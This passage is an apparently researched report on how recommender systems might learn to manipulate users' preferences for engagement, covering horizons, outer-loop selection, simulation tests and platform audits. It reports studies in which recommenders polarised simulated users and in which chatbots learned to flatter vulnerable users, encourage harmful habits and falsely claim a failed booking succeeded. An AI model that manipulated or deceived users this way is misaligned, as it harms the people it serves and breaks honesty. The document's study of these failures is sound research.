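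Their example is a recommender that could improve its accuracy by driving away users who are hard to predict. This incentive exists whenever some users are harder to predict than others. It stays hidden from a myopic learner, which doesn't account for how its recommendations affect the audience. It is revealed to a process that compares whole versions of the recommender after several months, because those comparisons include the effect on the audience. The system still may not act on the incentive, because learning which posts drive people away may be too difficult, or because changing the users who stay may improve accuracy more.

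The table applies these terms to the rain recording that follows the sourdough video.

| Incentive | Question to ask | Where the answer is |
|---|---|---|
| Present | Would showing the rain recording raise total measured engagement? | An experiment on users |
| Revealed | Does training, or the choice between versions, count engagement that comes later? | The training target and the length of the company's tests |
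| Pursued | Does the system show the recording because of that later engagement? | A comparison of versions trained with and without it |

A design review can answer only the question in the middle row. If the answer is no, the investigator can stop looking for a strategy. If it is yes, the system may still not pursue the incentive. The reasons Carroll and colleagues list include limited data, too little training, low capacity and a learner that settles for an adequate solution.

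A clean result may also stop holding when the system changes. If engineers switch the training target from clicks to weekly visits, they may reveal an incentive that was present all along. Krueger and colleagues warn that an apparently harmless change to the learning algorithm can do the same, so an investigator should repeat the review after every change to the target, the tests or the tuning process.

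### How far ahead a strategy has to look

A strategy pays only if the system's horizon, the number of future steps it counts, is long enough. The following example, which is illustrative and uses invented numbers, extends the one above. The user again clicks the familiar item 40% of the time and the unrelated one 10% of the time. Each showing of the unrelated item multiplies all later click rates on the familiar item by 1.1, up to a limit of 75%. If the system starts with k unrelated items and shows the familiar one for the rest of T steps, it earns:

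expected clicks = 0.1 × k + (T − k) × (0.4 × 1.1^k, or 0.75 if that is lower)

Over 30 steps, showing only the familiar item earns 12 clicks. Showing seven unrelated items first would raise the familiar item's click rate to 78%, but the rate is capped at 75%. This plan earns 0.7 clicks from the first seven steps and 17.25 from the other 23, for a total of 17.95, the highest total for any number of unrelated items. The next table shows how the result depends on the horizon.

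| Steps counted | Only the familiar item | One unrelated item first | Seven unrelated items first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 3.20 | 3.18 | 1.45 |
| 9 | 3.60 | 3.62 | 2.20 |
| 13 | 5.20 | 5.38 | 5.20 |
| 30 | 12.00 | 12.86 | 17.95 |

The seven-item plan breaks even at 13 steps, and no plan of this kind produces a net gain over eight steps or fewer. The user and the items are the same in every row, so a company could create or remove the strategy just by changing how many steps it counts.

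Many systems have no fixed cut-off and instead give distant rewards less weight. Sparr (2022), in *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems*, gives the standard formula, in which γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1:

total = reward now + γ × next reward + γ² × the one after + …

With γ = 0, the learner values only immediate clicks. In the example, showing one unrelated item loses 0.3 clicks now and gains 0.04 on each later step, so it increases total weighted clicks only if the weights of the later steps add up to more than 7.5. In an endless series, that happens when γ is above about 0.88. An investigator with access to the training code can look up the system's γ.

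The effect of one recommendation on real users is probably much smaller than 10%. The table below repeats the calculation for weaker effects. Its last column gives the number of viewers an experimenter would need in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting the change from a single later showing.

| Rise in later clicks from one showing | Steps before one showing pays | Viewers needed per group |
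|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 2,400 |
| 1% | 77 | 240,000 |
| 0.1% | 752 | 24 million |

Weaker effects therefore need both a longer horizon and much more data. But on the platform that ran the sleep campaign, users received about 400 videos a day, so 752 steps would take less than two days.

### Deployed systems that count later engagement

*Reinforcement Learning for Slate-based Recommender Systems* (2019), by researchers at Google, YouTube and the University of Texas at Austin, noted that most practical recommenders estimated immediate engagement and ignored long-term effects on users. One obstacle to estimating long-term effects is that a page shows several items together. There are about 2.6 × 10²³ ways to choose ten items from a thousand, too many for a system to learn the long-term value of each. The researchers showed that, under mild assumptions about how users choose, a system can calculate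 the value of a combination from the long-term values of its items. They tested the method in live experiments on YouTube.

A second YouTube project of that period dealt with learning from old logs. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains the problem with a simulation of ten items, where item 1 earns a reward of 1, item 2 earns 2, and so on. The old system showed the worst items most often. A new system that learned from the old system's log without a correction favoured the middle items and gave the best one less than 5% of its recommendations. When each logged choice was weighted by the new system's probability of making it divided by the old system's, the new system learned to favour the best item.

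Neither project shows how far ahead YouTube's current recommender optimizes. The company's more recent PLUM model targets the next click, although other parts of the system may factor in more than that.

*Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction* (July 2026) extends the correction to whole sequences. Training raises the probability of a recommendation according to the reward that followed it in the rest of the session. The model learns only from logged sessions, so the method multiplies the correction across steps, which makes long sequences difficult to use. If the new system is twice as likely as the old one to make each of ten recommendations, the correction gives that session a weight of 2¹⁰ = 1,024, and a few unusual sessions can dominate training. A session-level target could reward a change that takes effect within one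 visit, but it would not reward a bedtime habit that brings the user back the next day.

Kuaishou has gone further by training a recommender to shorten the time between a user's visits, with no fixed limit on how many visits count. Cai, Zuo and Xie (2023) describe it in *Reinforcing User Retention in a Billion Scale Short Video Recommender System*. They report that the company fully launched it in its main app and that it consistently improved retention and the number of daily users.

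A habit would directly improve that target. Suppose a user opens the app at 9 p.m. and again at 8 a.m. If calming videos lead the user to open it at 11 p.m. as well, the 11-hour gap becomes gaps of 2 and 9 hours, and the average falls to 5.5 hours, ignoring the length of the visits. The system would earn a better score whether or not the user wanted the habit. A recommender that built the habit because it improved the score would meet the definition of an unintended strategy. Of the systems discussed here, Kuaishou's has the clearest chain from recommendation to later reward. Its results do not show that it built habits this way, because better videos also bring people back sooner.

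Kuaishou's newer generative recommender, OneRec, also uses reinforcement learning, but an investigator would need to know whether its reward includes later visits before putting it in the same group.

In its published form, X's feed has a short horizon because every action that X counts in a post's score is a response to that post. The earlier notes left out the weights, but X published a larger release in August 2026. Business Standard's *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered* reports that the new code is 10 to 15 times larger than the previous release and includes the signal weights. Pensler's *Auf GitHub* reports that it also covers the filters for problematic content. X withheld the systems that use its language model Grok to predict whether a post breaks the rules.

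We can't tell from the published weights whether the feed is optimised for long-term results, because that depends on how X chose them. If its engineers set the weight of a reply by judgement, the feed remains myopic. If they tried several weights and kept the one that brought the most users back a month later, the weight reflects long-term retention, even though the model predicts only immediate responses.

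### A long horizon from outside the model

That is an outer loop, and it can favor long-term results even when the system's own training rewards only immediate ones. For example, a company might compare two versions of a recommender, both trained only on immediate clicks. Because of an accidental difference in their settings, version A shows only the familiar item, while version B starts with seven unrelated items. In a test of eight steps, A gets 3.20 clicks and B gets 1.45. In a test of 30 steps, A gets 12 and B gets 17.95, so the company adopts B. The longer test includes enough of B's later clicks to make up for its slow start, although neither version was trained to count later clicks.

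Further training would tend to undo this choice, because the familiar item gets more immediate clicks and B would drift back toward it. A strategy from an outer loop is therefore more likely to persist in settings that training does not adjust, such as the weights of different actions, the amount of exploration and the share of candidates from each source.

The outer loop is more powerful when it copies what each version has learned. Krueger and colleagues study population-based training, in which several learners train in parallel. After each interval, the worst-performing fifth receive copies of the best-performing fifth's settings and learned numbers, and the process then randomly changes the settings. Selection can therefore preserve a learned pattern of recommendations directly. A company that replaces one trained version with another does something similar more slowly. Carroll and colleagues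 suggest that ordinary training, retraining and tuning might push even systems with short-term targets toward manipulative strategies that work over the long term.

Meta now uses a language model to run much of one outer loop. *CORAL* (Azhar, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), published on 3 September, describes how the model retunes a live video recommender to raise engagement. The service gathers candidate videos from several sources, and each source gets a share of a fixed budget. Every three days, the model receives performance statistics for each source and a record of its last three rounds of changes and their measured effects. It proposes new shares, a conventional optimiser keeps them within the budget, and the software applies them to the live service.

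The first proposal slightly raised watch time but had no clear effect on viewing sessions. The second moved the budget too aggressively and had no measurable effect. After several more cycles, the settings raised sessions by 0.16% and watch time by 0.15% in a test on millions of users. Separate settings for different groups raised sessions by 0.23% among new users with little history. On another Meta service, the same software cut serving costs by millions of dollars a year without significantly changing engagement.

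Azhar and colleagues write that this works "with no engineer in the loop", because no engineer has to design each change. A person still supervises the process, but Azhar and colleagues expect automated limits to gradually replace that supervision.

CORAL counts sessions, which are visits to the app with at least one video view, so a change in habits would raise the measure even if the underlying ranking model predicted only the next response. At ten recommendations a day, one three-day cycle would cover 30 steps, enough to favour the seven-item plan in the example. The loop's record covers only nine days, so it would miss most of the benefit of a habit that takes two months to form, although settings from earlier rounds can persist for longer.

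CORAL also has only coarse controls. If links like the one from sourdough to rain bring people back, it can give more budget to a source that produces many of them, but it can't choose individual links. The reported gains don't show that this happened, since a source with better videos would also get more budget.

Automating the outer loop has two opposite effects on the risk. Azhar and colleagues say that CORAL cut a tuning cycle from several weeks of an engineer's time to a few days, with language model costs totaling tens of dollars per deployment. Companies can therefore run many more rounds of selection, which raises the risk. But a three-day round captures fewer delayed effects than a test that runs for weeks, which lowers the risk unless engineers lengthen the round. Expert testimony in the New Mexico case that Meta commonly relied on very short experiments suggests that speed often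 takes priority over measuring delayed effects.

### Russell's claim and the replies

The computer scientist Stuart Russell raised the best-known form of this concern in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*. He argued that a recommender can predict its users better if it makes them more predictable (as summarised in Ashton and Franklin, 2022, *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*).

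The claim doesn't require users to want more videos overall. Consider a person who watches one video every evening, choosing between cooking and music at random with equal probability. A recommender that shows one video can match the person's choice at most 50% of the time on average. If its recommendations gradually narrow the person's taste until they choose cooking on 90% of evenings, it can match their choice 90% of the time. The system then gets nearly twice as many clicks, although the person wants no more videos than before. Narrowing their taste to music would increase clicks just as much.

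The best case for Russell starts with the incentive, which is common because it exists wherever engagement depends on preferences and recommendations can change them. Kuaishou has launched a system that counts return visits without a fixed limit, so at least one large platform has met the design conditions. Carroll and colleagues reported in 2023 that several platforms, including YouTube and Meta, seemed to be considering longer-term targets and more powerful reinforcement learning. One of the original reasons for this change was to reduce clickbait, which gets clicks but later disappoints users. The same change creates the conditions for a long-term strategy, which would be harder to notice than clickbait. Outsiders rarely have the data that could reveal such a strategy, and a company that found one would have little reason to publish it.

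Sceptics can reply that the systems Russell describes are still the exception. X's published ranking predicts responses to each post, and LinkedIn's ranker has a similar structure. The incentive to make people predictable may exist in such systems, but training doesn't expose the model to it. This reply is good for the ranking model alone but weaker for the whole company if its managers choose the weights and versions by long-term results.

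A stronger objection is that preference change is very hard to learn from logs. Cai and colleagues, whose system depends on long-term feedback, say that retention results from many interactions and is difficult to attribute to one item or list. If a user watches 400 videos today and returns tomorrow, the system has one positive signal to distribute across 400 recommendations. De Pasquale and colleagues also cite sparse data and delayed feedback as obstacles to long-term targets. Sparr, whose thesis sets out to show that a designer could build a manipulative recommender, does not aim to prove that tampering happens now or is even possible with current systems.

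The logs may also contain no example of the strategy. If the old system showed the unrelated item at random 5% of the time, it would show it seven times in a row about once in 1.3 billion attempts. A learner that had to see the complete plan before adopting it would probably never adopt it. In the 30-step example, however, the first unrelated item raises the total from 12 to 12.86 clicks, and each of the next six raises it further. A learner that can estimate the value of one step at a time could therefore find the plan without seeing all of it.

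An outer loop gets less information. Each choice between two versions provides at most one bit, so a thousand choices provide at most 125 bytes. That can be enough to learn that more exploration or more calming videos bring people back, but not to learn millions of separate links.

Noise is therefore a much stronger objection to a strategy about one particular pair of items than to a broad one. Detecting a 0.1% effect takes tens of millions of viewers, and few pairs have that many. But a model that treats similar items alike can pool the evidence from thousands of relaxing videos, so it could learn to show them late at night even if no single video has enough data. If an unrelated link belongs to a learned strategy, the same pattern should appear across many similar pairs.

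Better predictions over time would not confirm Russell's claim. Ashton and Franklin note that when a recommender keeps retraining, it is hard to tell whether it has learned about its users, whether they have changed for other reasons, or whether it has taught them to behave in ways that suit its target. In the cooking example, a rise from 50% to 90% could also mean that the system had learned that the person cooks on weekdays and plays music at weekends.

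## Testing for a strategy in simulation

If a design review finds that training counts later engagement, engineers can test in simulation whether the recommender would learn to increase that engagement by changing its users. They build an artificial world in which changing users increases later engagement, train the recommender there, and check whether it learns to change them. They can repeat the test many times without putting real users at risk.

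### A wrong prediction that pays later

Krueger and colleagues designed two simple tests, which they call unit tests after the short checks programmers run on single pieces of code. In each test, a system can do well either in the intended way or by changing what comes next.

In the first test, a learner predicts two random numbers at every step. Both numbers average zero, so zero is the best prediction for each. The first number normally has a variance of σ². But whenever the learner predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the variance of the first falls to zero on the next step, which makes the first number perfectly predictable. The learner fails the test to the extent that it predicts more than 0.5 for the second number.

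The expected squared error of a prediction is the number's variance plus the squared distance between the prediction and the average. The second number has a variance of 1, so a prediction of 0 gives an error of 1 and a prediction of 0.5 gives 1 + 0.5² = 1.25. The wrong prediction therefore costs 0.25 per step and removes σ² from the error one step later. A learner that makes it at every step gains, over n steps:

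gain = (n − 1) × σ² − n × 0.25

If σ² is 0.25 or less, the wrong prediction never pays. If σ² is 1, it pays from the second step. If σ² is 0.3, it breaks even at six steps and pays from the seventh. (The prediction has to be slightly above 0.5, so the real cost is slightly higher.)

Ordinary training should pass this test. It moves each prediction in the direction that reduces the error on the current step, which for the second number is toward zero on average. The calculation does not include any later reduction in error on the first number.

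### A game against one's own last move

The second test adapts the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by betraying the other, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both betray. In this version, one learner plays against its own previous move. The table gives the learner's reward.

| Previous move | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −1/2 | −1 |
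| Cooperated | 1/2 | 0 |

Defecting always adds 1/2 to the current reward and takes 1 away from the next. A learner that always cooperates earns 0 per step, and one that always defects earns −1/2. Krueger and colleagues set the discount factor to zero, so the learner should count only the current reward and defect. Cooperation is therefore the failure here, because it means the learner is giving up reward now to get more later, which the set-up was supposed to rule out.

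Plain learners passed both tests almost every time. Population-based training, which regularly replaces the worst learners with copies of the best, often failed. It failed more often with larger populations, which are more likely to include an unusual learner, and with shorter intervals between replacements, which allow more rounds of selection.

Population-based training failed even when selection followed every step, so judging learners over many steps can't be the whole explanation. An example with five learners, adapted from one by Krueger and colleagues, shows another cause. All five cooperate and earn 0 until one switches to defecting. It earns 1/2, so selection replaces another learner with a copy of it. The copy also earns 1/2 on its first defection, but the original now earns −1/2. One step later, both defectors earn −1/2 while the three cooperators still earn 0, and selection begins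 to replace the defectors. Each learner's current reward includes the effect of its own last move, so selection can favour long-term behaviour even when it is based on only one step's reward.

This matters for companies that compare versions of a recommender over short periods. If each version keeps the same users from one comparison to the next, today's figures include the effects of what it showed them last week. A three-day test can then favor a version that slowly changes its users' habits.

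Q-learning, a standard method that keeps a running estimate of the reward for each action, sometimes failed the test even without an outer loop. With a discount factor of zero, it kept cooperating 80% to 90% of the time in three of five runs. Krueger and colleagues attribute this to the correlation between successive moves. While the learner mostly cooperates, an occasional defection earns 1/2 and raises the estimate for defecting, so the learner switches to defecting. Most of its defections then follow other defections and earn −1/2, which lowers the estimate until the learner switches back to cooperating.

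The failure rate was lower in a larger set of 30 runs, which included the first five. Ten of the 30 failed, and only because each run began with a particular artificial memory and starting state. Without those, the learner always ended up defecting. The result is fragile, but it limits what the design review can establish, because a discount factor of zero in the code makes a strategy much less likely but doesn't completely rule it out.

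### A repair that worked only in the unit tests

Krueger and colleagues proposed a fix called context swapping. Several learners run in parallel, each in its own copy of the world, and rotate to a different copy after every step. If a learner gives up immediate reward for a later benefit, it moves to another copy before the benefit arrives, and a different learner receives the benefit. Selection therefore doesn't favor the learner that gave up the reward.

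Swapping reduced failures in both unit tests to nearly the level of plain learners. The main exception was populations of ten with selection after every step, which still cooperated up to 20% of the time. Swapping also stopped Q-learning from settling on cooperation.

The team then used a simulated news feed with ten types of user and ten types of article. At each step a user arrives, the recommender puts one type of article at the top, and the user clicks on something that fits their interests. Seeing the top article makes that type of user more interested in its topic. The article also changes their loyalty to the service, depending on how much it interested them, and loyal types visit more often. A small neural network learned to predict the clicks.

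Krueger and colleagues ran 20 trials with 20 learners each, with and without selection for accuracy every ten steps. Selection made accuracy rise faster, users' interests change faster and further, and the mix of users change faster. After a few hundred steps, a single type of user typically made up the whole audience.

More accurate recommenders might change users more however they were trained, so the team also compared the two kinds of training at equal accuracy. Users changed more under selection than under plain training only when accuracy was above 60%, and they changed less below that. Krueger and colleagues conclude that only fairly strong learners can exploit the effect. That is plausible, but accuracy and change are hard to separate in this simulation because an audience of one type is easier to predict. The 60% figure therefore shouldn't be used as a safety limit for a real feed.

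Context swapping did not work in the feed. It had no significant effect on how much users changed under selection, and it slowed learning when there was no selection. The copies start with the same users, but each recommender changes the users in its own copy, so a learner that moves to another copy serves users who differ from those it was trained on. A company that rotated versions of its recommender among groups of real users could have the same problem.

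### Hardening political preferences

Kasirzadeh and Evans built a simulation in which the recommender serves one user at a time. It offers 30 political articles in a row, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. The table gives the five simulated users' initial chances of clicking.

| User | Left-wing article | Centrist article | Right-wing article |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong left | 40% | 10% | 10% |
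| Moderate left | 30% | 25% | 10% |
| Centrist | 20% | 40% | 20% |
| Moderate right | 10% | 25% | 30% |
| Strong right | 10% | 10% | 40% |

When a left-wing or right-wing user receives an article from the opposing side, their chance of clicking on their own side's articles rises by a random factor, up to a limit of 75%. Kasirzadeh and Evans based this rule on research in which exposure to opposing views on social media increased polarisation. The rule doesn't affect the centrist.

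The recommender's only inputs were how many articles it had offered from each source and how many of those the user had clicked. It learned by the simple form of Q-learning, which keeps its estimates in a table and provably approaches the best policy with enough training. The deep version common in industry has no such guarantee, so if a deep learner had passed the test, it might have done so only because it failed to find a better policy.

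For left-wing users, the learned policy had three phases. In roughly the first quarter of the session, it showed centrist and left-wing articles, which revealed the user's leaning. In the second quarter, it showed mostly right-wing articles, although these users clicked on only 10% of them. In the second half, it returned to left-wing articles, which users now clicked more often. Right-wing users got the same three phases with left and right swapped. The phases also appeared with simulated users the policy had not been trained on, and retraining produced much the same policy each time.

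The centrist user was the exception and mostly received centrist articles throughout. This is among the best evidence in the study, because the learner and its training were the same as in the other cases, and the only difference was that changing this user brought no gain.

Kasirzadeh and Evans also ran two comparison policies. One chose articles at random. The other chose at random for ten steps and then kept offering the source with the most clicks per article. The second got about as many total clicks as the learned policy. Kasirzadeh and Evans consider this an extra reason for concern, because training produced a tampering policy even though another policy was nearly as good.

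But the second policy is a poor example of harmless behaviour. Its ten random articles include about three from the opposing side, which accidentally harden partisan users. Showing the strong-left user only left-wing articles gets 12 clicks. If each opposing article raises the click rate by 10%, the second policy gets about 13 by showing only left-wing articles after the random phase, even though this user rarely clicks on most of the random articles. The policy therefore benefits from polarisation that it hasn't learned to cause.

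### Comparing with users who cannot change

A better comparison is between the learned policy and the policy that the same training would have produced if recommendations had no effect on users' preferences. Under the study's definition, the recommender is exploiting user tampering if the two policies recommend different things in any situation.

In a simulation this is easy to arrange. The engineer switches off the rule that changes preferences, trains a second recommender in the same way, and compares the two. Running each recommender's policy both with and without the rule also helps. The next table shows the results for the earlier 30-step example, in which each unrelated item raises later clicks on the familiar one by 10%.

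| Policy | Clicks if users can change | Clicks if they cannot |
|---|---|---|
| Only the familiar item | 12.0 | 12.0 |
| Seven unrelated items first | 17.95 | 9.9 |

The seven unrelated items gain about six clicks when users can change and lose about two when they can't, so their whole value comes from changing the user. A pattern that gained clicks in both cases would have another explanation, such as the recommender learning what a new user likes.

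Kasirzadeh and Evans define this test but don't report training the second recommender. The outcome is fairly predictable in their simulated world. With fixed preferences, each right-wing article shown to the strong-left user would reduce expected clicks by 0.3 and provide only information in return. A competent learner would therefore show a few at most, well short of a quarter of the session.

The definition is too strict to apply literally. Two training runs in the same world can produce policies that differ in situations that almost never occur, which would count as tampering under the definition. Engineers should therefore train several recommenders in each world and check whether the policies differ more between worlds than within them.

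A difference also isn't necessarily harmful. A recommender that varies its feed because repetition bores people would fail the test too. The test shows that the effect on users explains the pattern, but people still have to judge whether that effect is bad.

### Estimating the effect from logs

In both of these studies, researchers wrote the rule for how users change. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) shows how to learn the rule from logs instead. A neural network uses what each user saw and chose to estimate the user's current preferences and predict the next choice. To simulate a new recommender, engineers feed the network's predicted choices back in as if they were real, for as many steps as they need.

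The method requires an assumption about how preferences lead to choices, since logs record only the choices. It also works best if the logs come from several different recommenders, because the network has to extrapolate for any sequence that no past system showed, such as seven relaxing videos in a row.

Carroll and colleagues propose a limit on acceptable preference change, which they call "safe shifts". They choose reference preferences that seem unlikely to be a problem and measure how far a recommender moves users from them, so they don't have to define which changes are good. One reference is the user's initial preferences. The other is the preferences the user would have developed with random recommendations, which stand in for having no recommender.

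The distance is the value of the chosen items under the user's actual preferences minus their value under the reference preferences. In the 30-step example, the items in the seven-item plan get 17.95 clicks from the changed user and would get 9.9 from the original user, so the distance is 8.05. The distance is zero for the familiar item alone.

The team tested the idea on simulated users whose choices were more predictable in some regions of preference than in others, so a recommender could increase engagement by moving users to the more predictable regions. The table shows results for recommenders trained only on the current step and those trained by reinforcement learning on long-term engagement. The team also rewarded the penalised versions for the value of their items under both sets of reference preferences.

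| Recommender | Engagement | Value under initial preferences | Value under random-feed preferences | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-term | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Myopic, penalised | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long-term, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

Long-term training raised engagement by 31% over the myopic version, but the items it led users to choose would have been worth nothing to them under their original preferences. The penalty removed most of this change in preferences. It also reduced engagement by 30%, a loss that Carroll and colleagues describe as slight but that few companies would accept.

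A penalty also has to be large enough to change the best choice. In the 30-step example, if clicks and value under initial preferences have equal weight, the seven-item plan scores 17.95 + 9.9 = 27.85 and showing only the familiar item scores 24, so the plan still scores higher. The weight on value under initial preferences has to be about 3.1 times the weight on clicks before showing only the familiar item becomes the best choice.

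The network trained on logs ranked the long-term recommenders in the right order but overestimated the worst one, an unpenalised recommender trained in the learned simulation. It estimated a total of 7.17 for that recommender, when the true total was 3.36. Its estimate for the penalised recommender was 15.15, close to the true total of 15.52. The errors were largest where an investigator would most need accuracy, perhaps because the logs contained few users whose preferences had moved that far.

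Safe shifts measure how much users change but don't identify the cause. The myopic recommender also pushed preferences in the same direction as the long-term one, though less strongly. The log-based simulator is more useful for identifying a strategy because engineers can hold its estimated preferences fixed and run the comparison described above.

### Language models as simulated users

In many newer simulations, language models act as the users. In *Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2026) simulated 5,000 shoppers choosing office products and another 20,000 choosing toys and games. Each shopper had a profile based on a real Amazon purchase history and a memory of recent choices. In each of 15 cycles, every shopper picked one item from a list, and the researchers then retrained the recommender on the new choices. At regular intervals, the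 language model also rewrote each shopper's profile to reflect the shopper's choices.

The study measured whether recommendations grew narrower. Recommenders that generate item codes generally kept a wider range than two conventional recommenders. The range narrowed more with codes built from audience data than with codes built from content, and larger models kept a wider range than smaller ones.

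This set-up can't reveal a strategy for gaining engagement because engagement is the same whatever the recommender does. Every shopper chooses exactly one item per cycle, and nobody can leave or visit more often. Engineers could adapt it by letting shoppers buy nothing, quit or return early. To create the comparison world with fixed preferences, they could also stop the profile from changing and clear the memory of recent choices.

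*Quantifying the Potential to Escape Filter Bubbles* (2025) describes earlier simulations of filter bubbles with language-model users as limited in depth. Researchers who use language models still have to decide how users change. Yang and colleagues wrote instructions for revising profiles instead of a formula, and different instructions could produce more or less drift. Their assumption about how users change is harder to inspect in this form.

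Companies can also use simulated users to choose between recommenders. *SimUSER* (Bougie and Watanabe, 2025) reports that engagement among real people improved after a recommender's settings were tuned on language-model users. This suggests that such users can predict some real behaviour. This kind of tuning is also an outer loop, so it could select a strategy before any real person sees the system. If the simulated users change too easily, the loop could favour a pattern that has no benefit with real users.

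### Related results from chatbots and writing models

The clearest recent examples of learned manipulation involve chatbots rather than recommenders. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll et al., 2024) describes chatbots trained on ratings from simulated users. A chatbot writes its own messages, so it can lie or flatter, whereas a recommender mostly selects from existing content.

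In therapy-like conversations, some simulated users gave good ratings when the chatbot encouraged their harmful habits. The chatbot learned to encourage those users and give everyone else appropriate advice, even when only 2% of users rewarded the bad behaviour. With so few such users, standard tests for flattery and toxic language showed no difference between the trained chatbot and the original model.

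The researchers' attempts to fix the problem helped only partly. Adding safety examples did little, even when they made up 75% of the training data. In another task, the chatbot learned to tell users that a failed booking had succeeded. When the researchers used a second model to filter harmful conversations out of the training data, the chatbot stopped lying but learned to talk people out of booking at all.

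In much of this, the chatbot exploited weaknesses that users already had and got its reward at once, so its behaviour was not a strategy in the sense used for recommenders. The closest case was a task in which users asked for advice on a risky choice. If the chatbot persuaded them to go ahead, the simulated experience was pleasant and their later ratings rose. Williams and colleagues concede that this set-up is unrealistic.

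Recommender tests should report results for each group of users. If an unrelated link raises later clicks by 10% for 2% of users and does nothing for the rest, the average rise is 0.2%, which is easy to miss.

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained language models to write posts that simulated readers preferred. One model's win rate rose by 7.5 percentage points, while the share of its posts containing disinformation rose from 1.66% to 4.79%. In the other model, the same training was followed by a fall in that share from 7.78% to 5.53%, so a result from one model may not hold for another. The readers compared posts in pairs and their personalities were fixed, so the models could exploit existing tastes but couldn't gain by changing them.

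El and Zou also checked one of their results on people. In a sales task, human participants preferred the trained model's text in 520 of 925 comparisons (56%). This gives some support for using simulated readers to predict a single choice, but it doesn't test whether they can predict how people change over months, which is much harder.

### The objection that the effect is built in

The main objection to the recommender experiments is that their designers built in the effect that the recommender can exploit. Krueger and colleagues say that the users in their simulated feed change "by construction". Kasirzadeh and Evans describe their polarisation rule as greatly simplified. Carroll and colleagues say that they chose a setting in which a long-term recommender would act on its incentive, and that this may not be true of real settings.

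The objection is right that such experiments provide no evidence that real recommendations change people enough to be worth exploiting. We also can't infer how common strategies are from the number of published failures, because researchers looked for simulated worlds in which a failure would appear.

The objection is much weaker when the simulation is used to test a training method. In the unit tests, plain training passed and population-based training failed in the same world, so the world alone can't explain the failure. Medical laboratories use a similar check called a positive control, a sample known to contain the substance being tested for. Without one, a negative result could mean either that the substance was absent or that the test didn't work.

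A failure in simulation therefore shows that this training method can find and use an effect of this size if one exists. Whether the deployed system does so depends on whether real users respond similarly.

A learner may pass the test because training hid the incentive from it, or because it was too weak to act on the incentive. Williams and colleagues ran into the problem of a weak learner when they trained chatbots over as many as ten steps. Harmful behaviour did not clearly increase compared with one- or two-step training, but the longer training was so unstable that they blamed the method for the result. To tell the two explanations apart, engineers need to show that the same learner fails the test when they make the strategy easy and rewarding enough.

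### A protocol

The most informative test varies the number of steps the system counts, the outer loop, and the strength of the effect on users. Engineers should first work out the best policy in each case, so that they know when a pass is meaningful. The next table does this for the user in the 30-step example, giving the number of unrelated items that the most profitable plan shows first.

| Rise in later clicks from each unrelated item | 8 steps | 30 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
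|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1% | 0 | 0 | 0 | about 200 |
| 1% | 0 | 0 | 20 | 64 |
| 10% | 0 | 7 | 7 | 7 |

A pass in a cell with a zero is uninformative, because the strategy wouldn't increase clicks there. The strategy is also harder to find in some cells than in others. With a 1% effect, the best plan gets only 2.6% more clicks than always showing the familiar item over 100 steps, but 77% more over 1,000 steps. A learner that finds the strategy only with 1,000 steps is probably missing small gains in noisy data.

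The test then has five steps:

1. Train the company's own learning method in every cell, with no outer loop.
2. Repeat the training with an outer loop that chooses only settings, and again with one that also copies what each version has learned. Include runs in which versions keep their users between rounds and runs in which they get new ones.
3. Compare each result with the 0% row, where recommendations can't change users. This is the comparison that Kasirzadeh and Evans define.
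4. Keep everything else the same. *CoSimRec* (2026), a simulation of coordinated promotion campaigns, is a useful model because it fixes the rules for users' responses and the schedule of random seeds while it varies the campaigns and the recommender's feedback.
5. Add a run in which users respond as usual but their responses never reach the training data. This removes the process that Luo and colleagues think prolonged the sleep campaign's effects. If a pattern appears anyway, retraining didn't produce it.

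Each case needs many runs. A third of the runs failed in the larger set of Q-learning runs. If the true failure rate is one in three, five runs will all pass about 13% of the time, and 20 runs almost never will. Even 20 passes in a row are consistent with a failure rate of up to about 14%.

Testing each of the 16 cells without an outer loop and with each of two kinds of outer loop gives 48 cases, or 960 runs at 20 runs per case. Simple simulated users make this manageable. With 20,000 language-model users making 15 choices each per run, the same grid would require 288 million choices. Engineers should therefore complete the grid with simple users and save language models for the few cells where the result changes.

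| Result | Likely meaning |
|---|---|
| The pattern appears only where it pays and is absent in the 0% row | The training method can learn the strategy |
| The pattern appears only with an outer loop | Selection between versions is responsible |
| The pattern also appears in the 0% row | The cause is exploration, profiling or an error |
| The pattern never appears, even with a 10% effect and 1,000 steps | The learner is too weak for the test to be informative |

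The most useful number from the grid is the weakest effect that the company's method learned to exploit. Suppose it is 1% per showing. If real users change by 0.01%, the live system is unlikely to have learned a strategy based on this effect. If they change by 2%, the company has good reason to look for the strategy in that system.

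## Testing a live platform

Simulation can't show whether the system people use has learned a strategy, so investigators also need data from the live platform. Outsiders can record what the platform shows to an account. The company can also run a much better test by changing the system and measuring how users respond.

### What outsiders can do

Most audits use sock-puppet accounts. In *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok* (2026), Pecher, Tuna and colleagues ran 68 of them, each with an assigned interest. Each account searched for its topic and watched at least 25 matching videos in full, liking and bookmarking them. After a day's pause, it browsed the For You feed for about an hour a day for nine or fifteen days. The language model GPT-4.1 classified each recommended video from its description and a transcript, and the account watched the relevant ones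 and skipped the rest after a second or two.

An account's earlier activity can affect its later results, so *Empire Amplifier* (2026), an audit of YouTube in Kyrgyzstan, used each account only once. *Auditing Algorithmic Personalization in TikTok Comment Sections* (2026) trained accounts on partisan channels, then checked that TikTok was recommending videos of the intended political leaning before measuring anything else. Without this check, a negative result may only mean that the recommendations had not adapted to the account's interest. Most audits of TikTok have used its website, although many people use the app. *When 'For You' Isn't For You* (2026) extends such audits to the app.

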